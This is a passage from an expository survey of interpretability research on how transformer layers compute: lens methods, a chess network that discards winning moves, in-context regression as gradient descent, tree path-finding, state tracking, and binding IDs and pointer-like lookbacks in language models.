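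It corrects a fault in the logit lens. In 2020, a writer using the name nostalgebraist applied the logit lens to GPT-2 and found that the predictions approached the final answer fairly steadily. It works less well on other models. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, for example, Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers the lens often just returned the current token, not a plausible next one. The tuned lens first adjusts the activations with a matrix and a constant for each layer:

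$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Belrose and colleagues trained the lens parameters $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to match the model's own final predictions rather than the correct next words, so that training does not reward the lens for learning facts the model lacks.

The constant $b_\ell$ is needed because later layers in language models make additions that do not average zero, contrary to Greff and colleagues' condition. The logit lens leaves out this predictable average. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average prediction differed from the model's by about 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the average predictions of two Pythia models of very different sizes differed by 0.0068 bits. This bias makes it hard to read the logit lens's output as a series of improving estimates, since a sensible estimate should not drift in a predictable direction.

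In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens's predictions tended to converge smoothly on the final output, and their perplexity fell from layer to layer. We would expect some of this in any network, because a later lens has fewer layers between it and the output. But a lens trained for one layer also usually worked on nearby layers with a modest loss, so neighbouring layers store predictions in similar ways. And when Belrose and colleagues deleted directions from one layer of a Pythia model, the directions that most affected the lens's predictions also tended to have the most effect on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. So the lens decodes information that the model uses, but this doesn't establish that later layers improve that information step by step.

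A network may also need more layers to settle on an answer for some inputs than for others. Belrose and colleagues counted the layers a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model needed before its leading answer stopped changing. On all eleven tasks for which they report results, this number tended to be higher for examples the model had learned later in training, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. Harder examples may need more refinement, or they may depend on information that only later layers supply.

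The layer at which an answer first appears also depends on the lens used. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) tested a language model on written chess reasoning with a *Jacobian lens*, which converts a layer's activations into the form the final layer uses before decoding them. At layer 28, this lens identified the next chess piece to be mentioned about 94% of the time, while the logit lens almost never did. An answer that seems to appear suddenly near the output may therefore have been present earlier in another form.

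Later layers can also make an answer worse. Belrose and colleagues gave three language models prompts whose examples had wrong labels, and used the tuned lens to read each layer's prediction. Accuracy peaked at about 40% to 45% in an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer. They were repeating an experiment by Halawi and others, who had found the same pattern with the logit lens.

### A chess network that discards correct moves

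Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many such reversals in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine. They studied the network that proposes moves, without the search that normally accompanies it. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, according to *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024).

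Sandmann and colleagues adapted the logit lens to play chess using the moves that each layer would choose. In a tournament between layers, playing strength increased with depth, but unevenly. The rating rose quickly from 351 for the input encoding alone to 993 after six layers, then slowly to 1,082 after eleven, and then jumped to 2,268 after all fifteen. The correlation between each layer's ranking of the moves and the final ranking stayed near zero through the middle layers and rose sharply only near the end, whereas it should have risen gradually if the layers were refining one ranking. The probabilities were about equally spread out at every layer, so the layers were reordering the moves rather than concentrating probability on the same ones. In one puzzle, the layers favored queen moves at first, then captures, then checks, then a quiet rook move, and only at the end the winning knight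 sacrifice.

The correlation result depends on the logit lens, which can be inaccurate for middle layers. A tuned lens might find more agreement, but Sandmann and colleagues point out that such methods penalise the disagreements they wanted to study. The middle layers' moves did at least beat those of the earlier layers.

Sometimes the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the final layer. Sandmann and colleagues call these positions *forgotten puzzles* and collected 8,648 of them. In 63.4%, the winning move still ranked first after the last attention layer, so the final MLP caused the change. The winning moves were mostly checks and captures, many of them part of a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with quieter moves. In 97% of cases, the network's own estimate of the chance of winning was higher for the winning move than for its replacement.

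Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. They shifted the activations just before the last layer so that the network put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. But with the same shift, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the shift did more than restore discarded answers. The causal experiments covered only one network and don't show how its weights produce the preference.

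Despite the forgotten puzzles, the last layer raised the rating by about 600 points and helped the full engine on puzzles the network solved. A condition on average error, such as Greff and colleagues', can be met even when a layer makes some of the network's answers worse, as long as it improves them on average.

### One layer repeated six times

In *tabular foundation models*, more of what the layers do is repetition. These transformers receive a table with labels on some rows and predict the missing labels without further training. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) skipped, repeated and swapped the layers of six such models on 49 classification tasks.

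Skipping an early layer usually did the most harm, while skipping a middle or late one did little. Balef and colleagues also fitted a separate output layer at each depth to measure accuracy after a skip. Accuracy often fell immediately and then recovered over the following layers. This suggests that several layers do overlapping work. Separate contributions like those in the dog-scoring network would not explain the recovery, because no later layer there could make up for a missing score. Repeating certain layers slightly improved two of the models. But swapping layers generally did harm, more than it does in large language models. If the layers had all performed the same operation, their order would not have mattered. Balef and colleagues suggest that some layers have specialised, or that changing two layers at once is harder to recover from.

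They then trained three small models: one with six layers, one with a single layer, and one that applied a single layer up to six times. The single-layer model was clearly worse, but the repeated layer did almost exactly as well as six separate ones. This is better evidence of serial dependence than any of the removal experiments. If each pass had not depended on the results of earlier passes, it would have added the same thing every time, and the single-layer model could have matched the repeated layer by making one larger addition. Repeating one layer was enough for the task at this scale, though separately trained layers may not learn to repeat one operation. All three models were small and performed worse than the leading tabular models, so the result may not hold for larger models.

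## Have trained networks been found running known algorithms?

Several small transformers, each trained for a single task, run algorithms that researchers can write down step by step. Some perform one step per layer, and others perform many. The strongest evidence comes from swapping particular activations, and the weakest is a similarity between two curves.

### Linear regression as gradient descent

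The tabular models predict missing labels from the labelled rows in their input, without changing their weights. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, and language models do it too when a prompt contains a few worked examples. Its simplest form is linear regression. The input contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ with $y_i = Wx_i$, followed by a new $x$, and the network must predict the matching $y$. Every input uses a different $W$, so the network can't memorise it in training.

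Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one attention layer can take a step of gradient descent on this problem. The usual way to find $W$ is to start with a guess and repeatedly add

$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top ,$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A transformer can't store a new $W$ in its weights while it runs, but it doesn't have to. Subtracting $\Delta W x_i$ from each target $y_i$ has exactly the same effect on the errors as adding $\Delta W$ to $W$. So the layer changes the data instead:

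$$(x_j,\, y_j) \leftarrow (x_j,\; y_j - \Delta W x_j), \qquad \Delta W x_j = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i} y_i\,(x_i^\top x_j) \quad \text{if } W = 0 .$$

An attention head without softmax computes the sum on the right when $x_j$ is the query, the $x_i$ are the keys and the $y_i$ are the values. Attention without softmax is called *linear attention*.

Take the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6) and the new input 4, for which the right answer is 12. With $\eta = 0.2$, the first layer predicts 0.1 × (3×1×4 + 6×2×4) = 6. It also reduces the two targets to 1.5 and 3, the parts that this prediction rule doesn't yet explain. The second layer does the same with the reduced targets and adds 3, which brings the prediction to 9. (The network in fact accumulates −6 and −3, and its output layer flips the sign.)

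Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single linear attention layer on problems with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step. Since different methods can give the same predictions, they also compared the weights. After a simple rescaling, they averaged the trained weights with the hand-built ones, and the resulting layer did as well as either. The trained layer also behaved like gradient descent on inputs larger than any in training. When they applied it repeatedly, with each step scaled down, the loss kept falling as it does in gradient descent, although they had trained the layer to be applied only once.

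Deeper networks beat the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant they call GD++, in which each layer also transforms the inputs by

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^\top)\,x_j ,$$

where $X$ contains all the example inputs. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions in which they vary most, so that one learning rate suits all directions better. A looped network that applied one layer twice agreed almost perfectly with GD++. A network with five separate layers agreed too, but only after the researchers had tuned a learning rate and a $\gamma$ for each layer, ten numbers in all. Averaging its weights with the constructed ones now raised the loss. The claim that training finds this particular construction is therefore well supported for one layer and less so for five.

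These networks received each $x$ and its $y$ together in one token. When $x$ and $y$ came as separate tokens, a two-layer network matched one gradient step, not two. The first layer apparently copied neighbouring tokens together so that the second layer could take the step.

### A method faster than gradient descent

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, trained a more ordinary transformer, with 12 layers and softmax, on up to 40 examples with 20-dimensional inputs. They fitted a new output layer at each depth to see what the network could predict there. The predictions improved much faster than gradient descent would allow. They were closer to those of the *iterative Newton method*, which estimates the inverse of a matrix $S = X^\top X$, where each row of $X$ is now one example input:

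$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k X^\top y .$$

In the small example, $S$ is 1² + 2² = 5, so $M$ should approach 1/5, and $X^\top y$ is 15. If $M$ starts at 0.1, the first two predictions are the same as before.

| Prediction for x = 4 | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 6 | 9 | 10.5 | 11.25 |
| Iterative Newton | 6 | 9 | 11.25 | 11.95 |

Gradient descent halves the error at each step. Newton's method squares the error, measured as a fraction of the answer, so it falls from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/16 to 1/256. Gradient descent needs eight steps to match the accuracy of Newton's fourth prediction and sixteen to match the fifth.

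Fu and colleagues matched each layer to the number of Newton iterations whose errors were most similar to its own. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer corresponded to about three more iterations. Some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps. The difference was largest when the inputs varied 100 times more in some directions than in others. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps, but the transformer still did about as well as 21 Newton iterations.

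Fu and colleagues also prove that a transformer can run $k$ Newton iterations in $k + 8$ layers. The trained network progressed about three times as fast as this construction's one iteration per layer, so the proof does not describe what the network learned. Because BFGS, another fast method, fitted in much the same way, Fu and colleagues claim only that the network runs some method that uses curvature, meaning how the slope of the loss changes. Their evidence is that the network's errors and predictions are similar to those of such methods. They did not identify where the network stores $M$, if it stores it at all. The evidence does suggest serial dependence, because Newton's formula contains powers of $S$ up to $2^{k+1} - 1$ after $k$ iterations, and the natural way to get such high powers in a few layers is to multiply the results of earlier layers.

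### Do language models learn from examples in this way?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that such experiments provide little evidence about language models. The regression networks were trained only to learn from examples of one kind of task, whereas a language model is trained to predict ordinary text and develops the ability to use examples along the way.

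The hand-built weights also look nothing like a real model's. At the size of LLaMA-7B, over 99.99% of the entries in von Oswald and colleagues' key and query matrices would be zero, but Shen and colleagues found far fewer entries close to zero in the actual model. Because the construction divides by the number of examples, it strictly needs different weights for four examples than for eight.

Shen and colleagues also point out that gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result regardless of their order. When they put eight examples into LLaMA-7B's prompt in ten different orders, the model's predictions changed considerably. The predictions changed less when the researchers trained the model on the same examples with SGD or Adam, variants of gradient descent for which order can matter. Training on the examples also shifted the model's predictions in a different way from putting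 them in the prompt, whether the training changed the whole model or only the value matrix of one layer.

The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that a prompt acts like ordinary training of the model. They are weaker evidence against the idea that a few layers fit a small model to the examples, because Shen and colleagues could not search every part of the network for one. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

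The same small architecture can learn from context in several ways. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from *Markov chains*, in which the current state sets the probabilities of the next one. Each chain had ten states, and the researchers varied the number of chains in the training data.

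When trained on many chains, the network learned a method that also worked on new ones. The first layer attended to the previous state at each position. The second layer used this to find earlier occurrences of the current state and predicted whatever had tended to follow them. Researchers call such a pair of layers an *induction head*. With few chains, the network instead identified which training chain had produced the sequence and used that chain's memorised probabilities. To do this, it pooled information about neighbouring states from the whole sequence into a summary of the chain, which changed how later components responded to the current state. With an intermediate number, the network learned the general method first and later replaced it with the memorised one. The network also learned two cruder strategies that used only how often each state occurred.

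Gibson and colleagues traced these circuits by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed. With small adjustments, networks restricted to the traced connections kept much of their performance. Both main methods depend on results from an earlier layer, but neither repeats one operation from layer to layer as gradient descent does.

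### Climbing a tree one level per layer

These regression methods are iterative refinement, but finding a path through a tree is not. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, trained a transformer to find such paths. It had six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million weights. Each prompt listed the links of a random tree with 16 nodes, then a goal and the root. The network had to output the path from root to goal, one node at a time. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

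Going down from the root is hard because a node can have two children, and nothing nearby shows which one leads to the goal. Going up from the goal is easy because every node has only one parent. Suppose the root is 3, the goal is 12, and the list includes the links 3→9, 9→5 and 5→12.

1. The head in layer 1 copies the upper node of each link to the position of the lower node, so the position for 12 now also holds 5. It copies the goal, 12, to the last position in the prompt.
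2. The head in layer 2 looks for the link that ends in 12 and brings back 5.
3. The head in layer 3 looks for the link that ends in 5 and brings back 9.
4. The head in layer 4 looks for the link that ends in 9 and brings back 3, the root. The network now has the whole path and outputs 9.

The network follows pointers, since the node that each attention head retrieves determines where the next head attends. The five layers after the first let it climb five links.

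Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with causal scrubbing. If the account is right, the head in layer 4 contributes only the node three links above the goal, so replacing its output with the output from another tree that has the same node in that position should not affect performance. They made such replacements for every head, and the network kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five links. A head that contributed nothing would also pass this test. But on longer paths, the same replacements in the last two layers led to confident wrong answers, so at least those heads matter, and on longer paths they must be doing something besides climbing the tree.

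For longer paths, the network starts several climbs at once. It no longer needs some positions in the prompt, such as commas or nodes already copied elsewhere. It stores other nodes from the tree in these *register tokens* and climbs from each of them in the same layers. If the last position has climbed from the goal to some node B, and a register token has climbed from B to A, the network can join the two pieces and jump straight to A. To test whether the network uses the stored pieces, the researchers replaced the register tokens' activations after layer 4 with those from another tree. This had no effect on paths of up to four links, very little at five, and a large effect on longer paths. The register tokens are therefore working memory, and the role of their activations depends on what the network stored there rather than on the original comma or node.

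The network also uses a heuristic to choose moves. In the last two layers, each link lowers the score of its child node and raises the score of its parent node, except that links leaving the current node have no such effect. As a result, scores fall for dead ends elsewhere in the tree, stay about the same for most other nodes, and rise for children of the current node that have children of their own. This favours moves that keep the path going, even when the network hasn't computed where they lead.

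Brinkmann and colleagues trained the network on shuffled lists of links but analysed it only on lists ordered from the bottom of the tree to the top. The prompt also gave each node two symbols, one for the upper end of a link and one for the lower end. They do not claim that language models solve such problems in the same way. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same kind of task in a one-layer transformer that writes out the path from goal to root and then reverses it.

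### Combining rearrangements instead of updating a state

Sanford and colleagues' networks made up to 16 hops in six layers by doubling, while Brinkmann and colleagues' network mostly climbed one link at a time. Networks also learn to double when tracking shuffled objects, such as balls under cups. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers to give the arrangement of three or five objects after each of 100 successive rearrangements. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text.

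Updating the arrangement once per layer would take about a hundred layers, far more than these models have. Li and colleagues found no sign of this method even where the models had enough layers for it. They also didn't find a method that handles the whole list in a fixed number of layers, which is possible in theory for three objects. All the networks they analysed in detail used one of two other methods.

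In the *associative* method, which Liu, Ash and colleagues described, successive layers combine longer and longer stretches of the list. Position 8 first combines rearrangements 7 and 8, then 5 to 8, then 1 to 8. Until the last step, it holds only a rule such as "whatever was first is now third", not an arrangement of the objects. Every layer does the same kind of work on the previous layer's results, but each has its own weights, so no step counter is necessary.

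The other method first rules out half of the possible arrangements, 3 of 6 or 60 of 120. Any rearrangement takes either an odd or an even number of swaps, and so does the whole list of rearrangements combined. Counting the odd rearrangements is enough to tell which applies to the whole list. Some early attention heads in these networks attended specifically to the odd rearrangements. The network then identified the final arrangement among the remaining half by combining longer and longer stretches of the list, as in the associative method.

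Li and colleagues' main causal test used pairs of lists that differed in their first rearrangement. They ran the network on the altered list but restored the original activations for the first few positions at one layer, to see whether the original answer came back. Restoring the start has no effect once later positions have taken in the information they need from it. If the network made one update per layer, the stretch that could be restored without effect would grow by one position per layer. In the trained networks, it grew exponentially. The networks that used the shortcut also had a middle region where restoring the activations recovered part of the answer but left the odd-or-even part wrong, as the second method predicts.

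Li and colleagues point out that although an algorithm must produce these patterns, finding them doesn't prove that a network runs it, because other calculations could spread information in the same way. In the networks with the shortcut, the second stage seems brittle and may rely partly on memorised cases. These networks generally failed at shorter lengths than the associative ones, though they could still correctly classify arrangements as odd or even at lengths where they no longer got the exact arrangement right.

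Even the order of the training data could change which method a network learned. Pythia models usually learned the associative method if they had already been trained on ordinary language, and the shortcut if they started from random weights. GPT-2 models split about evenly. Training a model to predict only odd or even first could also push it towards the shortcut. Some trained transformers therefore track state by combining steps in a tree, but this is not a property of the architecture.

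### Belief propagation over the available layers

In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study artificial languages in which every sentence is generated from a hidden tree. The symbol at the top produces two symbols below it, each of those produces two more, and the bottom row is the sentence. The network predicts each word from only the words before it.

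*Belief propagation* is the best possible method for this. It passes *messages*, which are lists of probabilities, between neighbouring points in the tree. Messages first go up from the words to the hidden symbols that could have produced them, then down towards the next word. For example, suppose the network has read three words of a four-word sentence made of two pairs. The first pair reveals the hidden symbol above it, which gives some evidence about the top of the tree. This evidence might make the second pair's hidden symbol P with probability 75% and Q with probability 25%. If the third word fits both equally well, and P would continue with "b" and Q with "c", the next word is "b" with probability 75%. Each step needs the result of the one before it, so a tree with $L$ levels takes $2L - 1$ steps in sequence.

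Doshi and colleagues built a theoretical network that performs one step of belief propagation in each layer and compared it with trained transformers. They used two languages that share the upper part of the tree but have different words and different rules near the bottom. The activations for a sentence and its translation should be most alike in the middle layers, where the messages concern the shared symbols, and less alike near the input and the output. The trained transformers showed this pattern. Their trees had four levels, so belief propagation takes seven steps, and the main networks had eight layers. The same pattern appeared in other networks with at least seven layers, stretched over any extra depth.

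If this reading is right, a network can spread one procedure over however many layers it has. But the evidence is a match between similarity curves rather than direct observation of messages being exchanged. Doshi and colleagues also chose one setting of the theoretical network, the rate at which used messages fade, because it fitted the trained networks better. These particular languages also allow a shortcut of $L + 1$ steps, and some trained networks looked more like the shortcut, depending on the amount of training data and how often it mixed the two languages. OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary language model, has a similar peak in its middle layers for English and Polish. Belief propagation predicts this peak, but almost any process that goes from words to meaning and back to words would also produce it.

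### Looking ahead in chess

Jenner and colleagues' *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* reports that the network the chess engine Leela uses to propose moves represents future moves. When activations were exchanged on single squares, the squares involved in later moves of the best line had an unusually large effect on the first move. Some attention heads carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. In positions with a single best line, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

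The exchanges are evidence that the network uses information about the future when it chooses a move, but they don't show how it obtains that information. It could work through a line move by move, or recognise common tactical patterns together with their consequences. In the simplest version of the first idea, every few layers would look one move deeper. That fits poorly with Sandmann and colleagues' later finding that the ranking of moves hardly approached the final one until near the end of the network. But look-ahead could still take place in activations that don't yet have the form of a ranking. Recurrent networks allow a clearer test of planning, because researchers can give them extra passes before they have to move.

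### How the steps fit into layers

| Task | Progress per layer | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, one linear layer | One gradient step | Trained weights match constructed ones |
| Regression, 12 layers | About three Newton-like iterations in the middle layers | Errors fall at the same rate |
| Path in a tree | One link, with several climbs side by side | Exchanging head outputs and register tokens |
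| Rearranging objects | The stretch covered doubles | Restoring activations from the original run |
| Hidden-tree languages | One message, or part of one in deeper networks | Similar curves across layers |
| Chess | Unknown | Exchanging activations on squares |

Trained networks run one step per layer mainly when they have enough layers for all the steps. When a task needed more steps than the network had layers, the network learned to do more in each layer, by joining separately computed pieces of a path, combining rearrangements or using a faster method for regression. We should expect this when depth is fixed and training rewards only correct answers.

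Training strongly favoured an exact procedure in these networks because it covered one task with a huge number of random cases, and memorising them would have helped little. A language model divides its layers among many tasks and can often do well with partial knowledge. In Li and colleagues' experiments, model size had little effect on which method the model learned, but earlier training on text could have a large effect. So scale isn't the only difference between the small networks and the large ones.

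There is some evidence that different language models share internal mechanisms. Schiffman examined six models, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million weights to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion, and found that in each one a single direction largely controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Removing it made agreement worse, and reversing it made the models produce the wrong form throughout longer texts. But whether the subject is singular or plural is an input feature, and storing it takes no repeated procedure. His other test, which was closer to an algorithm, used sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The same models computed the receiver through small subspaces at two places in the network. A single linear operation connected the first subspace to the second, and it transferred from one family of models to another.

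## Do language models store pointers?

To answer questions about a short story, large language models store values that work much like pointers. The best-studied of these values record an item's position in a sequence, such as "second drink mentioned", and attention heads then use that position to fetch the item. In longer lists these values become imprecise, and the models also rely on other kinds of lookup.

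### Looking up a word by the word before it

The simplest learned lookup is the induction head, the pair of attention layers that Gibson and colleagues' networks learned for new Markov chains. Suppose a text contains the name "Ada Byron" and, some pages later, "Ada" again. At "Byron", a head in an early layer copies in the previous word, so that position also holds "Ada". At the later "Ada", a head in a deeper layer uses the current word as its query. The query matches the copy of "Ada" stored at "Byron", so the head retrieves "Byron" as a prediction of the next word.

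Neither head needs a pointer, because the lookup is like searching a document for a name, and no activation has to record where "Byron" is. Prakash and colleagues explain that in an induction head, information about the first "Ada" goes only to the token after it, whereas in the mechanism they found, the model makes two copies of one reference and puts one beside the stored information and the other where it will later need that information.

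### Labels that link a person to a country

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt looked for a shared reference of this kind in LLaMA-30B. For example, they told the model that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. The pairs differ from prompt to prompt, so the model can't have memorised the answer in training and has to link Bob to Thailand in its activations.

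Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model gives each pair a *binding ID*, an abstract label that it adds to the activations for both the person and the country:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

Here $e$ is the person, $a$ is the country and $k$ is the number of the pair. The $b$ terms are the label and don't depend on the person or the country. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose label matches his.

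To test this, they ran the model on another prompt with different people and countries. In the original prompt, they replaced the activations for "France" with those for the new prompt's first country and kept all other activations fixed. When asked about Alice, the model now favoured the new country, while its answers about Bob stayed the same. So the copied activations contained a country and a link to whichever person came first.

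Feng and Steinhardt tested whether the link was just the country's position in the text. They altered the position codes so that the activations for the two people appeared to have swapped places. The model's answers hardly changed, though they would have switched if it had relied on position.

They also changed the labels directly. They used 500 samples to estimate the average difference between the two labels, then added it to one country's activations and subtracted it from the other's, which should swap the labels. They did the same for the people.

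| Change to the activations | Correct about first person | Correct about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' labels | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's labels | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Random changes of the same size | 97–98% | 100% |

Guessing would give 50%, so scores near zero mean the model consistently chose the other person's city. Swapping both sets of labels restored the right answers because the labels matched again.

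The labels also worked with new content, as pointers should. In prompts with three pairs, removing the labels reduced accuracy to about chance (33%). Restoring labels estimated from the same task raised it to 88%. Labels from a task about fruits gave 80% and labels from one about coloured shapes gave 71%, but labels from a task with biographies gave only 47%. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model, but they also found a question-answering task for which the model used a different mechanism.

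A binding ID is like the number on a cloakroom ticket, which matches the number on a coat without describing the coat. These experiments show what the model stores, but not how it gets from the question to the answer.

### A pointer that leads to another pointer

Prakash and colleagues traced that route in stories about two characters. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The right answer is "coffee" when the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when it is what she believes the bottle contains. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the model they describe in most detail, got about 95% of such questions right, and the experiments used stories whose questions it answered correctly.

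According to their account, the model gives each character, container and drink an *ordering ID*, which records whether it is the first or second of its kind. The model uses these IDs in what Prakash and colleagues call a *lookback*, which has four parts:

- The *source reference* is the original ordering ID, for example the one at the token "Carla".
- The *address* is a copy of the reference at an earlier token that the model may need to return to.
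- The *payload* is the information stored beside the address.
- The *pointer* is another copy of the reference, at the later token that needs the payload.

Attention dereferences the pointer by using the pointer as the query, the address as the key and the payload as the value. This suits a model that processes a story before the question, because it can store addresses alongside any information that might be needed and get the pointer from the question later.

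Answering the question about Carla takes two lookbacks.

1. **Binding lookback.** The token "coffee" holds the address "second character, second container". The question supplies a pointer with the same two IDs. The payload it brings back is the drink's own ordering ID, "second drink".
2. **Answer lookback.** "Second drink" now serves as a pointer. It matches the ordering ID at "coffee" and brings back the word itself.

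The answer lookback can't begin until the binding lookback has produced its pointer, so the procedure has serial dependence.

The decisive experiment used 80 pairs of stories. In the story paired with the original, Carla acts first and fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with another new drink. The question is the same, so the right answer is now "tea". Prakash and colleagues copied the activations at the prompt's last token from the run on this story into the run on the original, one layer at a time.

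| Layer of the exchange | Answer to the original story | What the copied activations contain |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | Beer | A pointer to the first drink |
| After 56 | Tea | The drink itself |

"Beer" was the wrong answer to the original story, and the other story didn't mention beer, so the copied activations must have held a pointer that later layers applied to the original story. Exchanging the activations after layer 56 produced the other story's drink in all 80 cases, so the model apparently follows the pointer between layers 52 and 56.

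The exchange used the token's whole state, so the result doesn't depend on finding a suitable subspace. But a test with only two drinks can't show exactly what the pointer contains, because "first drink" and "not the most recent drink" would give the same answers.

Another experiment supports the claim that the address and the pointer are copies of one reference. Prakash and colleagues replaced the activations at the character and container tokens with those from a story in which the order was reversed. This change alone generally left the answer the same, as expected if the address and the pointer both change and still match. When they also froze the activations at the drink tokens, the address kept its old value and the model gave the other drink.

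The model appears to use another lookback when the story adds that one character can see the other. Exchanging the activations for that sentence at layers 10 to 23 changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink. Exchanging those for the question and answer tokens did the same after layer 31. Between those layers, only exchanging both sets worked, which makes sense if one contains the address and the other the pointer. Prakash and colleagues aren't sure what this lookback fetches, but they think it is the ordering ID of the character who is seen.

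They also found preliminary signs of the same mechanism in BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories. There the pointer appeared at layers 33 to 51 and the answer after layer 59.

### What happens with twenty pairs

Ordering IDs explain the answers well when there are two or three groups of items, but not when there are many. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) designed exchanges that distinguish three ways of finding the answer. The first list below comes with the question "What does Tim love?", and the second with "What does Ann love?"

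| Place | First list | Other list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |

The normal answers are "tea" and "pie". The researchers copied the last token's state from the run on the other list into the run on the first, just before the model retrieves its answer. The new answer depends on what that state contains:

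- With the *positional* mechanism, it contains "second pair", so the model answers "jam".
- With the *lexical* mechanism, it contains the name "Ann", so the model finds Ann in the first list and answers "ale".
- With the *reflexive* mechanism, it contains a pointer to the word "pie", so the model finds that word and answers "pie".

The reflexive mechanism solves a problem that arises because tokens can't attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the token "Tim" can't contain information about tea because it comes first. A search for a name labelled "tea" would therefore fail to answer "Who loves tea?" But the token "tea" can store a pointer back to "Tim". To answer the question, the model retrieves this pointer from "tea" and follows it.

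Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In a small Gemma model given a list of 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost completely controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many others came from nearby groups. For these middle positions, the model relied more on the reflexive mechanism when the answer was the first item in its group, and on the lexical mechanism when it was the last. The other models showed a similar pattern.

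They then wrote a formula for the score of the candidate answer in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_P\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_L\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_L] + w_R\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_R].$$

The positional mechanism points to group $i_P$, but its contribution is a bell curve $\mathcal{N}$ that also raises the scores of neighbouring groups and is wider in the middle of the list. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms each raise the score of exactly one group, $i_L$ and $i_R$ respectively. The $w$ terms are fitted weights, and those for the lexical and reflexive mechanisms can differ from group to group. On a scale where 1 means identical, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the Gemma model's answer probabilities after the exchanges. An exact positional pointer alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely.

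The probabilities were averages over many prompts, so the fit doesn't show that the model combines all three mechanisms in each answer. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) allows for the possibility that a model uses different mechanisms on different prompts, and examines how the type of position code affects the mix.

The reflexive mechanism is hard to test because a pointer to "pie" and the answer "pie" predict the same result. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguished the two by replacing "pie" in the other list with "cod", which does not occur in the first list. The model did not answer "cod" after the exchange, but it did when they made the exchange one layer later, after retrieval. So the earlier state contained a reference that failed when its target was missing, similar to a dangling pointer in a computer program.

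Even so, the reflexive pointer identifies a word more than a place. It finds "pie" third in the first list, although "pie" was second in the list the pointer came from. The lexical mechanism searches by name, like an induction head. Of the three, only the positional mechanism clearly stores the answer's location rather than what to look for, and it is the one that becomes unreliable in long lists.

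Long stretches of text between the items make this worse. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the lexical mechanism also weakened. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

### Redirecting a pointer after a swap

A program can swap the contents of two boxes by moving the objects, or by leaving them in place and exchanging the pointers to them. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found that language models do something closer to exchanging pointers. In their example, box R contains a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy. The prompt then includes an instruction to swap the items in R and S, followed by a question about what R contains.

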